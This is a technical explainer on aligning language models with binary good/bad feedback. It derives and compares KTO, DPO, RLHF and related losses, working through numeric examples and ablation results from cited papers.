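# Learning from good/bad labels in language model alignment

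## Good/bad labels and how language models are trained on them

Binary feedback is a label that records only whether a single language model response is good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chat assistant's answer. Developers use these labels to align a model, which means making the answers people want more probable and the answers they do not want less probable. The more established alignment methods require human comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), published in 2024, and several related methods train directly on the single labels.

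Suppose a user types "The sky is", the model continues with "green.", and the user clicks thumbs down. The record contains a prompt, a response and a label. A preference pair for the same prompt requires a second response, and its label shows only which of the two is better.

| Kind of record | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | The sky is | green. | bad |
| Preference pair | The sky is | A: blue. B: green. | A is better |

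The prompt comes from the *TRL documentation*, which uses it to illustrate both formats. TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. A developer can split the pair into single labels by marking "blue." good and "green." bad, and TRL does this automatically when a training method requires single labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) split pairs the same way for their experiments in *KTO* and called the underlying assumption naive. The answer a rater prefers may only be the better of two bad ones. Turning single labels into pairs is often impossible, because the thumbs-down on "green." can become half of a pair only if someone also supplies a better answer to that prompt.

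A desired response is one labelled good, and an undesired response is one labelled bad. These terms also refer to the better and worse responses in a preference pair. Unpaired data consist of labelled responses, but a prompt need not have both a good and a bad response.

### Response probabilities and supervised finetuning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step probabilities, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

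$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, y_t its t-th token and θ the model's adjustable parameters. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.04. Answers of several hundred tokens have minute probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The symbol π stands for the policy, the model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Those probabilities sum to one, so whatever a training step takes away from one response goes to others.

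Supervised finetuning is the simplest way to change the policy. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of each response, token by token. Pretraining, the earlier stage, uses the same objective on a large body of general text. Supervised finetuning only trains the policy to imitate examples, so when the feedback is binary, it uses the desired responses and discards the undesired ones.

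### The reference model and the implied reward

Methods that do use undesired responses usually start from a finetuned model and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, to measure how far the policy drifts. The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that procedure developers first train a separate reward model on preference pairs, so that it assigns a numerical score r(x, y) to any response. They then train the policy to maximise

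$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the reference model's. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for poor answers. Second, the penalty preserves variety, whereas a policy trained only to maximize reward might converge on a single high-scoring answer.

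The same comparison can be made for one response at a time. The implied reward of a response is the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's, and its unit is the nat. Suppose that training has moved the two answers about the sky as follows:

- "blue.": from 0.40 to 0.60, so the implied reward is log(0.60/0.40) = +0.41 nats
- "green.": from 0.10 to 0.05, so the implied reward is log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 nats

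The implied reward is positive if the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a response that went from one in a million to two in a million would have a higher implied reward than "blue.", although the policy would still almost never produce it.

The KL divergence is the average implied reward over responses drawn from the policy. If the probabilities of all other answers about the sky shrink in proportion, from a total of 0.50 to 0.35, the average is about 0.08 nats. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and is never negative, even though single responses can have negative implied rewards.

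The source of the training responses also matters. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from another model, from people or from an earlier version of the same model. Thumbs-down clicks gathered last month are off-policy once the developer has updated the model, and some may be about answers that the current policy would rarely give.

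### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF requires a reward model and repeated sampling from the policy during training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither and trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. Researchers usually compare methods that train on binary feedback with DPO.

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises this objective is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

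$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is β times the implied reward. The second is costly to estimate, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids it by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, with y_D for the desired and y_U for the undesired response:

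$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_D,\,y_U)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_D \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_D \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_U \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_U \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss has no separate KL penalty; the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). A single labelled response has no second response to cancel β log Z(x), so a method for unpaired data needs another baseline. KTO uses a reference point, which is an estimate of the KL divergence.

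In the example, the implied rewards differ by 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10 nats. With β = 0.1, the term in brackets is σ(0.11), or about 0.53, and the loss is 0.64. Before training, both implied rewards were zero, so the loss was 0.69.

Each training step follows the gradient of this loss, which has one part that raises the log-probability of the desired response and another that lowers that of the undesired response. Both parts have the same weight, β times σ of the difference between the undesired response's scaled implied reward and the desired one's. The σ factor is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong, one half when the two implied rewards are equal, and near 0 when the desired response is far ahead, so a pair has little effect on training once the policy orders it correctly by a wide margin. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make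 the model's text degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, it can decrease even while both responses become less probable, provided that the undesired response's probability falls by a larger factor.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. One task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

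### Why single labels, and what came before KTO

Binary feedback is attractive mostly because users can give it while using a product as they normally would. They only have to judge an answer they were already reading, and many products already have a thumbs-down button. To give a preference, someone has to read two answers to the same question, which few users have any reason to do. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary feedback as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences, but they offer this as motivation and do not measure it. How useful a single label is compared with a preference pair is a separate question.

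Machine translation researchers faced this problem first. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used feedback from eBay, where users saw one translation of each product title. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because the learner finds out how good the chosen output was but nothing about the alternatives. Users gave about 148,000 star ratings on 69,412 titles, but the ratings were too unreliable to improve the translations. The translations did improve when the researchers used clicks on search results to infer whether a title matched what the buyer was looking for.

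Judging one output at a time is not necessarily less reliable than comparing two. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale, while 14 others chose between two translations of the same sentence. Agreement between raters was low and almost identical in the two groups (0.23 and 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Training on the ratings of those 800 translations still raised the system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by more than a point.

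*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) presented unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of undesired text. For each token the model should avoid, it adds a loss of −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the loss shrinks as p falls. The models of the time repeated themselves badly, so the method targeted repeated words and phrases, which a program identified without human labels. Ordinary likelihood training on real text continued alongside. The method reduced the repetition but worked less well as a general way of learning from bad examples.

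An alternative available by 2023 never deliberately lowers a probability. The developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each piece of text, trains the model on all of it in the ordinary way, and supplies the "good" marker when the model is in use. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this from the start of pretraining on a small model of 124 million parameters, using labels from automatic scorers. The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Unlikelihood training also cut toxicity substantially but barely reduced leaks of personal information or breaches of a code style guide. Adding the markers only in later finetuning worked less well than using them throughout, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to the model having to unlearn undesirable behaviour it had already learned. The finetuned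 models also trained on at most half as much labelled text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding the markers later.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, compared the two approaches by testing whether finetuned models could pick which of two dialogues people had preferred. Finetuning with good and bad markers did better than supervised finetuning on desired responses alone, so the model learned something useful from the undesired responses. Adding an unlikelihood loss on the undesired responses made the model worse than supervised finetuning alone.

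KTO followed in 2024 and brought back the direct push against undesired responses, now measured against a reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that it matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Later work has tested that result, and much of it turns on three questions:

- How do methods that train on binary feedback compare with methods that train on preference pairs?
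- Are undesired responses harder to learn from than desired ones, and if so, why?
- How much data do single labels save?

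## How KTO scores one response against a reference point

KTO compares the implied reward of each labelled response with a reference point $z_0$, the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. Training pushes desired responses above $z_0$ and undesired responses below it, and the push weakens when a response is far from $z_0$ in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived this scheme from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options.

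### From monetary gambles to a training loss

Under expected utility theory, a rational person values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Prospect theory adds that people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which deals with KTO for image generators, gives a person's current wealth as an example.

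In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman presented people with monetary gambles and asked what sure sum they would consider equal to each gamble. They proposed this value function to describe the answers:

$$v(d) = d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for gains } (d \ge 0), \qquad v(d) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} \ \text{ for losses } (d < 0)$$

Here d is the outcome minus the reference point. The exponent α sets the curvature. Its median across individuals was 0.88, and because this is below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor λ sets how much more steeply value falls for losses than it rises for gains, and its median was 2.25. This greater sensitivity to losses is called loss aversion.

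With the median values, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. A person with this value function who weighs both outcomes of a coin flip equally would refuse an even bet of $100 and would want a prize of about $251 before risking $100.

The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves it out because users never see all the responses a model might have given, or their probabilities.

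To turn the value function into a training loss, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace money with the implied reward, $r_\theta(x,y)$. They also replace the original curve with the logistic function σ, because the curve's exponent makes it numerically unstable during training and its slope grows without limit as the outcome approaches the reference point. The logistic function has a similar S-shape, steepest in the middle and flatter on both sides, without these problems. A constant β sets how quickly it flattens. In prospect theory's terms, a larger β describes a person who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses.

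The last change concerns loss aversion. Two weights take the place of λ: λ_D for desired responses and λ_U for undesired ones. The loss is the average over the dataset of

$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if } y \text{ is desired} \\ \lambda_U\,\bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesired} \end{cases}$$

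The loss is near zero when a desired response's implied reward is far above z₀, or when an undesired response's implied reward is far below it. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on preference optimization, writes the second line as λ_U σ(β(r − z₀)), which is equivalent because 1 − σ(a) = σ(−a).

### Estimating the reference point

DPO can be written in the same terms, with the undesired response in the pair as the reference point. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that people judge a response against all the responses the model might have given. The reference point is therefore the average implied reward over the policy's responses, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

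In principle this choice solves the problem that the term β log Z(x) poses for single labels. For the optimal policy, β times the implied reward equals the true reward r* minus β log Z(x). The same holds on average over all responses to the prompt, so subtracting the average removes the term:

$$\beta\bigl(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\bigr) = r^*(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\left[r^*(x,y')\right]$$

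If KTO used a separate reference point for every prompt, it would therefore measure how much better a response is than the policy's average answer to that prompt. But computing these reference points would require sampling many responses to each prompt at every step, and DPO and KTO are meant to avoid that computation. KTO instead uses a quick estimate and shares it across a batch, the group of examples that the model processes in one step.

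The estimate reuses responses already in the batch. Each prompt x_i gets a response y_j that belongs to a different prompt, so that "The sky is" might precede a recipe for lasagne. Both models compute the probability of that mismatched response, and KTO averages the m implied rewards:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\right)$$

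If four mismatched responses have implied rewards of 3, 1, −2 and 6 nats, the reference point is their average, 2 nats. If the rewards are −3, 1, −2 and 0, the average is −1 and KTO uses zero instead. A true KL divergence cannot be negative, but this average can, because the policy did not produce the mismatched responses and rarely would. Clamping at zero removes the negative values, but the result is still a biased estimate of the divergence.

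The mismatched pairs do capture generic drift. Suppose training makes the policy more likely to produce friendly, fluent English whatever the prompt. The implied reward of a desired response might rise from 5 to 15 nats, but the reference point might also rise, from 2 to 12. The difference is still 3 nats, so the loss has not improved. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the policy therefore has to learn what specifically makes a response desired.

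KTO treats the reference point, z₀, as a constant when it computes the gradient. Its value affects how much each labelled response counts, but training never adjusts the model to change it. If the gradient did pass through z₀, training on a desired response would also lower the probability of the mismatched responses used to estimate z₀, and training on an undesired response would raise that probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues found training much more stable without this effect.

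Sharing one reference point also has a drawback. Log Z(x) differs between prompts, and a common baseline cannot remove the difference, so some prompts can have systematically higher implied rewards than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of the labelled response. In an earlier text, Ethayarajh and colleagues justified the shared value by assuming that log Z(x) averages to zero across prompts.

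The quality of the estimate also depends on batch size. Hugging Face's KTO Trainer, a widely available implementation, requires more than one example per device because a single example has no other response to pair with its prompt. Its documentation recommends at least four examples per step and warns that smaller batches give poor estimates even if the developer accumulates many of them before each update.

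### How much each response counts

The gradient of the loss determines what a labelled response does to the model. With s = σ(β(r − z₀)), it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y) = \mp\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, s(1-s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, and the sign is minus for a desired response and plus for an undesired one. Training moves against the gradient. A desired response therefore changes the model in the same direction as in supervised finetuning, and an undesired response changes it in the opposite direction. The factor λ_y β s(1 − s) sets the size of the push.

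With β = 0.1, both weights equal to 1 and a reference point of 2 nats, a desired response with an implied reward of 5 nats has s = σ(0.3) = 0.57. Its gradient weight is 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.024. An undesired response whose implied reward has already fallen to −40 nats has s = σ(−4.2) = 0.015 and a gradient weight of about 0.0015, roughly one seventeenth as large.

| Implied reward (nats) | s | Loss if desired | Loss if undesired | Gradient weight |
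|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| −18 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0105 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.0244 |
| 22 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.0105 |
| 44 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.0015 |

The weight is the same for both labels and approaches zero at both ends of the curve. This is useful for an undesired response at −40 nats, because the policy has already learned to avoid it and pushing further would achieve little. Long responses can reach the flat ends after modest changes to each token, because the implied reward is a sum over tokens. In a response of 400 tokens, −40 nats means that the probability of the whole response has fallen by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but the average is −0.1 nats per token, so a typical token has become only about 10% less probable.

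A desired response at −40 nats also has a weight of 0.0015, even though its loss is near its maximum. In DPO, by contrast, a pair's weight approaches its maximum of β, here 0.1, when the policy badly misranks the pair.

Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this property of KTO a possible advantage, because human labels contain mistakes and a response that stays far on the wrong side of the reference point may be mislabeled. If someone accidentally clicks thumbs down on an excellent answer, and the rest of the data has already made similar answers much more probable, the mistaken label has little effect. This protection is absent when training starts. The policy and the reference model are identical at that point, so the implied rewards and the reference point are all zero, and every example has the maximum weight of 0.025. A wrong label therefore has its full effect until other examples have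 moved the policy away from it.

The same property can also make KTO underfit. Some examples are far on the wrong side because they are difficult, and the model may need them, but KTO cannot distinguish them from mislabelled ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when there are enough of both noise and contradictions.

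An earlier version of *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* claimed that KTO does not learn at all from desired responses with sufficiently low rewards or undesired ones with sufficiently high rewards. The latest version, which revises proofs from the 2024 conference publication, states instead that an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its distance from the reference point grows, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. Because there is no cutoff, a large number of examples far on the wrong side of the reference point can still have some effect together.

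### Choosing beta, the weights and the learning rate

Ethayarajh and colleagues found β = 0.1 close to the best value on most datasets. A lower β spreads the curve out, so responses far from the reference point keep more influence. A response 42 nats away has about 6% of the maximum weight at β = 0.1, compared with 96% at β = 0.01. This is why, in the latest version of the paper, they suggest fixing underfitting with a lower β and more passes through the data.

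When β is very small, the weight is nearly constant, and KTO on desired responses alone behaves much like supervised finetuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods using the same desired responses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, supervised finetuning scored 1.5 points or less, as did KTO with β = 0.01 (1.0% and 1.5%, respectively), while KTO with β = 0.1 scored 12.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the higher β did worst, scoring 29.5% compared with 33.4% for the lower β and 33.2% for supervised finetuning.

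The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, has to suit β. Hugging Face recommends values between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. When β is 0.1, it recommends no more than 10⁻⁶ for most models. The learning rate should be lower when β is lower. For small datasets, Hugging Face recommends making more passes through the data and keeping the learning rate within this range.

Both λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default. Developers change them mainly when one label is much more common than the other. With n_D desired and n_U undesired responses, the quantity to control is

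$$\frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U}$$

Hugging Face recommends choosing λ_D and λ_U so that the ratio (λ_D × number of desired responses) / (λ_U × number of undesired responses) is between 1 and 4/3. For a dataset with 1,000 desired and 10,000 undesired responses, setting λ_U to 1 would put λ_D between 10 and 13.3. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested such imbalances by discarding part of their data. They found that a ratio of 4/3 worked best on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, regardless of which label was rarer, while a ratio of 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from AI models. They suggest a larger λ_U when avoiding bad responses is especially important.

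### Removing one component at a time

KTO's derivation combines a reference point, an S-shaped curve and a reference model, any of which could be unnecessary. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested them separately on Zephyr-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with supervised finetuning but no further alignment. They trained every variant for one pass through UltraFeedback.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average of six benchmarks |
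|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| KTO, concave value | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO, risk-neutral value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

All figures are percentages. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges responses to general instructions.

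The shape of the curve mattered most. The concave variant minimises −log σ where KTO minimises 1 − σ, which gives badly misplaced examples the largest gradient weight, as in DPO. In the worked example, a desired response at −40 nats would have a weight of 0.099, about 68 times its weight under KTO. The variant lost 11 points on GSM8K and more than 9 on BBH, which brought its scores close to DPO's on the same data (40.0 and 44.1). This is the best evidence that reducing the influence of badly misplaced examples helped KTO here, though it comes from one dataset, whose AI ratings Ethayarajh and colleagues regard as noisy.

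The risk-neutral variant replaces the curve with a straight line. Every response then has the same weight throughout training, so training keeps lowering the probability of an undesired response however improbable it has become. The reference point also no longer affects training, because on a straight line it only adds a constant to the loss. The BBH score fell to 6.1%, far below the starting model's. The policy still scored slightly above the starting model on GSM8K and well above it on AlpacaEval 2, so it had not collapsed in general.

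Fixing the reference point at zero had a smaller effect. It lowered scores by 4 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH and 1.8 on average. These differences may be partly chance. Every reported GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a 200-question test. With 200 questions, a single score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The evidence for the reference point is therefore weaker than the evidence for the S-shaped curve.

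Training without a reference model saves the memory a second model would occupy, and scores fell by only 1.1 points on average. That variant also used λ_D = 1.75, so the comparison changes two things at once.

On TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages, KTO scored 31.2, lower than both the starting model (36.3) and the concave variant (36.6).

### Contradictory labels

Users often disagree about what a good answer is, and the weights determine how KTO resolves this. Suppose many users label the same response, and a share p label it good. All these labels have the same factor s(1 − s), so the response becomes more probable if pλ_D is greater than (1 − p)λ_U. With equal weights, more than half of the labels must be good. With λ_D = 4/3 and λ_U = 1, about 43% is enough. If λ_U were 2.25 and λ_D were 1, matching the human median for loss aversion, 69% of the labels would have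 to be good.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related theorem about preference pairs. It considers a prompt with only two possible responses, y_a and y_b. A majority share p of the comparisons favours y_a and the rest favour y_b. For KTO, each comparison becomes one good and one bad label, λ_D equals λ_U, and the reference point stays fixed during the update. The theorem has two parts:

- The optimal DPO policy gives the minority's choice y_b the higher probability if $p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a \mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)$.
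- A KTO update raises the probability of the majority's choice y_a relative to that of y_b.

With a 60–40 split, β = 0.1, and a reference model that gives y_b 100 times the probability of y_a, DPO reaches its optimum when the ratio of y_a's probability to y_b's has grown by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. The probability of y_a has then risen from about 1% to 37%, so y_b is still the more likely answer. KTO has no such stopping point, because every update favours y_a as long as the conditions of the theorem hold, although the updates shrink as the responses move away from the reference point.

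The difference between DPO and KTO is smaller than it first appears. DPO also moves the policy towards the majority's choice, and the minority's choice stays ahead only if the reference model strongly favoured it to begin with. The first part of the theorem describes the policy DPO ends with, while the second describes the direction in which KTO moves. Real prompts also have a vast number of possible responses, so probability taken from one disputed answer can go to any of the others.

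The guarantee requires equal weights. With human-like loss aversion (λ_U = 2.25 and λ_D = 1) in the same example, the first KTO update would push both responses down and lower the probability of the majority's choice relative to the other.

The earlier version stated the theorem for two people whose preferences contradict each other. In the worst case, DPO lowered the expected value for both, while KTO left the policy unchanged. The KTO result corresponds to an even split in the present version, where the good and bad labels on each response cancel exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, including Rawlsian ones, which give priority to the people who are worst off.

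### How much of prospect theory remains

KTO's default settings treat gains and losses symmetrically, although Hugging Face describes the method as weighting the two kinds of response differently "to reflect human loss aversion". Both weights default to 1 and the logistic curve is symmetrical, so a response 10 nats below the reference point has the same gradient weight as one 10 nats above. The recommended ratio ranges from 1, which is neutral, to 4/3, which favours gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring gains is the reverse of what Tversky and Kahneman found.

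The weights also differ from λ in Tversky and Kahneman's original function, where λ applies to outcomes below the reference point. In KTO, λ_U applies to every response with a bad label, whether its implied reward is above or below z₀. Raising λ_U increases the influence of bad labels but does not make the value curve steeper below z₀ than above it.

The most successful feature in the ablations is the strong reduction in the influence of distant examples. It comes from the logistic function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues substituted for numerical reasons, and not from the experiments on gambles. The original curve from those experiments has an exponent of 0.88 and is almost straight, so its slope at a distance of 42 from the reference point is still 73% of its slope at a distance of 3. Under KTO's logistic curve with β = 0.1, the corresponding figure is 6%.

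A more basic difficulty is that people do not experience the implied reward. Participants in the original studies considered sums of money, but a user reading an answer does not know how far its log-probability has moved since training began. Ethayarajh and colleagues connect the implied reward to what people experience through the RLHF objective, under which the optimal policy's implied reward reflects the true reward apart from a term that depends on the prompt. This relation may not hold earlier in training, before the policy is optimal. They also think people's value function for text almost certainly differs from their value function for money, and leave the right one as an open question.

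Another theorem in the paper is meant to explain why maximising human value might work better than fitting preferences. Adding the same positive constant to the true reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the comparisons between responses nor the optimal policy, but it increases the value σ(β(r* − z₀)). Two reward functions can therefore produce the same preferences but different levels of human value. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a method can fit preferences perfectly without maximising value.

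The latest version adds the explicit condition that the reference point stays the same when the rewards shift. But in KTO's own derivation, the reference point is the average reward of the possible responses, so it would shift by the same constant and the difference in value would disappear. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect better results from KTO unless people judge responses against a standard that does not move with the rewards.

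### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider family that they name human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\bigl(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,Y')]\bigr)\right] + C$$

r_θ is the implied reward, which may include a scaling factor such as β. Q is a distribution over responses that supplies the reference point, and v is any function that never decreases. The coefficient a_{x,y} cannot be zero, and C is a constant that depends only on the data. For DPO, Q puts all its weight on the undesired response of the pair, v is log σ and a is −1. PPO-Clip, the loss in the standard version of PPO, also qualifies. The proof of this in the latest version of the paper uses a mixture of the policy's distribution and the reference model's, weighted so that the average implied reward is exactly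 zero.

The definition requires very little psychology, since it does not require loss aversion and v may have any curvature as long as it never decreases. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that "human-aware" is an analogy with "hardware-aware" computing methods and does not mean that a loss function understands people. In practice, the definition mainly picks out losses that measure the policy's change from a reference model. When the policy and the reference model are identical, a HALO must have the same value whatever that model is. Ordinary finetuning with good and bad markers fails this test because its loss still depends on the probability that the model assigns to the text.

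To find out whether membership matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia and Llama families. They compared two HALOs with two other methods:

- DPO, a HALO
- a simplified PPO, also a HALO, which trained on a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for each desired response and −1 for each undesired one
- finetuning with good and bad markers
- SLiC, which combines a loss on the gap between paired responses with ordinary likelihood training

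GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the desired responses in the test data. The HALOs did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with HALOs reached a win rate of 50%. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, no method improved much on supervised finetuning alone.

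The simplified PPO was the more important result for binary feedback. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, using only the two fixed rewards and no learned reward model. But it was unstable and sensitive to its settings, so Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a better loss that could use the same kind of signal.

The experiment is limited evidence that human-aware losses (HALOs) are better as a class. The four methods differ in many ways besides whether they are HALOs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that it is impossible to call HALOs categorically better. The ablations on Zephyr-SFT also show large differences within the class. The concave and risk-neutral variants of KTO are both HALOs, but their average scores were 3.5 and 10.2 points lower than standard KTO's.

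## Other training objectives for unpaired labels

KTO is one of several losses that can use a good or bad label on a single response. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats the labels as classes in ordinary classification. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) splits DPO's loss into a part that depends on labels and a part that does not. Other researchers treat such losses as measures of how far apart the good and bad responses are, and derive new losses from other measures. All of these methods keep the implied reward, and they differ mostly in the baseline they subtract from it and in how strongly a badly misplaced response affects training.

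In the formulas below, u is the implied reward multiplied by β, written u_D for a desired response and u_U for an undesired one.

### Training the implied reward as a classifier

A binary classifier gives each item a number called a logit, which the logistic function σ converts into the probability that the item belongs to the positive class. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses u as the logit and "good" as the positive class. The standard classification loss, binary cross-entropy, is then −log σ(u) for a good response and −log σ(−u) for a bad one.

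A line of algebra connects this loss with DPO. For any two numbers a and b,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

Taking logarithms, with a = u_D and b = −u_U, gives

$$-\log\sigma(u_D - u_U) \;<\; -\log\sigma(u_D) - \log\sigma(-u_U)$$

The left side is the DPO loss on a preference pair, and the right side is the classification loss on its two responses. Each term on the right involves only one response, so a developer can average the two terms over separate collections of good and bad responses. Jung and colleagues conclude that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss.

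Before training, every u is zero, so the DPO loss is 0.69 and the classification loss is 1.39. The inequality alone therefore guarantees an improvement in the DPO loss only after the classification loss has fallen below 0.69. For a pair placed symmetrically around zero, that requires a gap of about 1.76 in u, or 17.6 nats when β is 0.1. The bound becomes tighter as the responses separate, because the extra terms e^(−u_D) + e^(u_U) shrink.

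The reward shift makes these terms smaller still. Subtracting the same constant δ from both u_D and u_U leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the inequality holds for every δ, and the extra terms are smallest when δ is halfway between u_D and u_U. Suppose training has made both responses in a pair less probable, with implied rewards of −20 nats for the desired response and −40 for the undesired one. With β = 0.1, u is −2 and −4, and the DPO loss is 0.13. The classification loss without a shift is 2.15. Nearly all of it comes from the desired response, which the classifier places in the wrong class even though its u is well above that of the undesired response. With δ = −3, the classification loss falls to 0.63.

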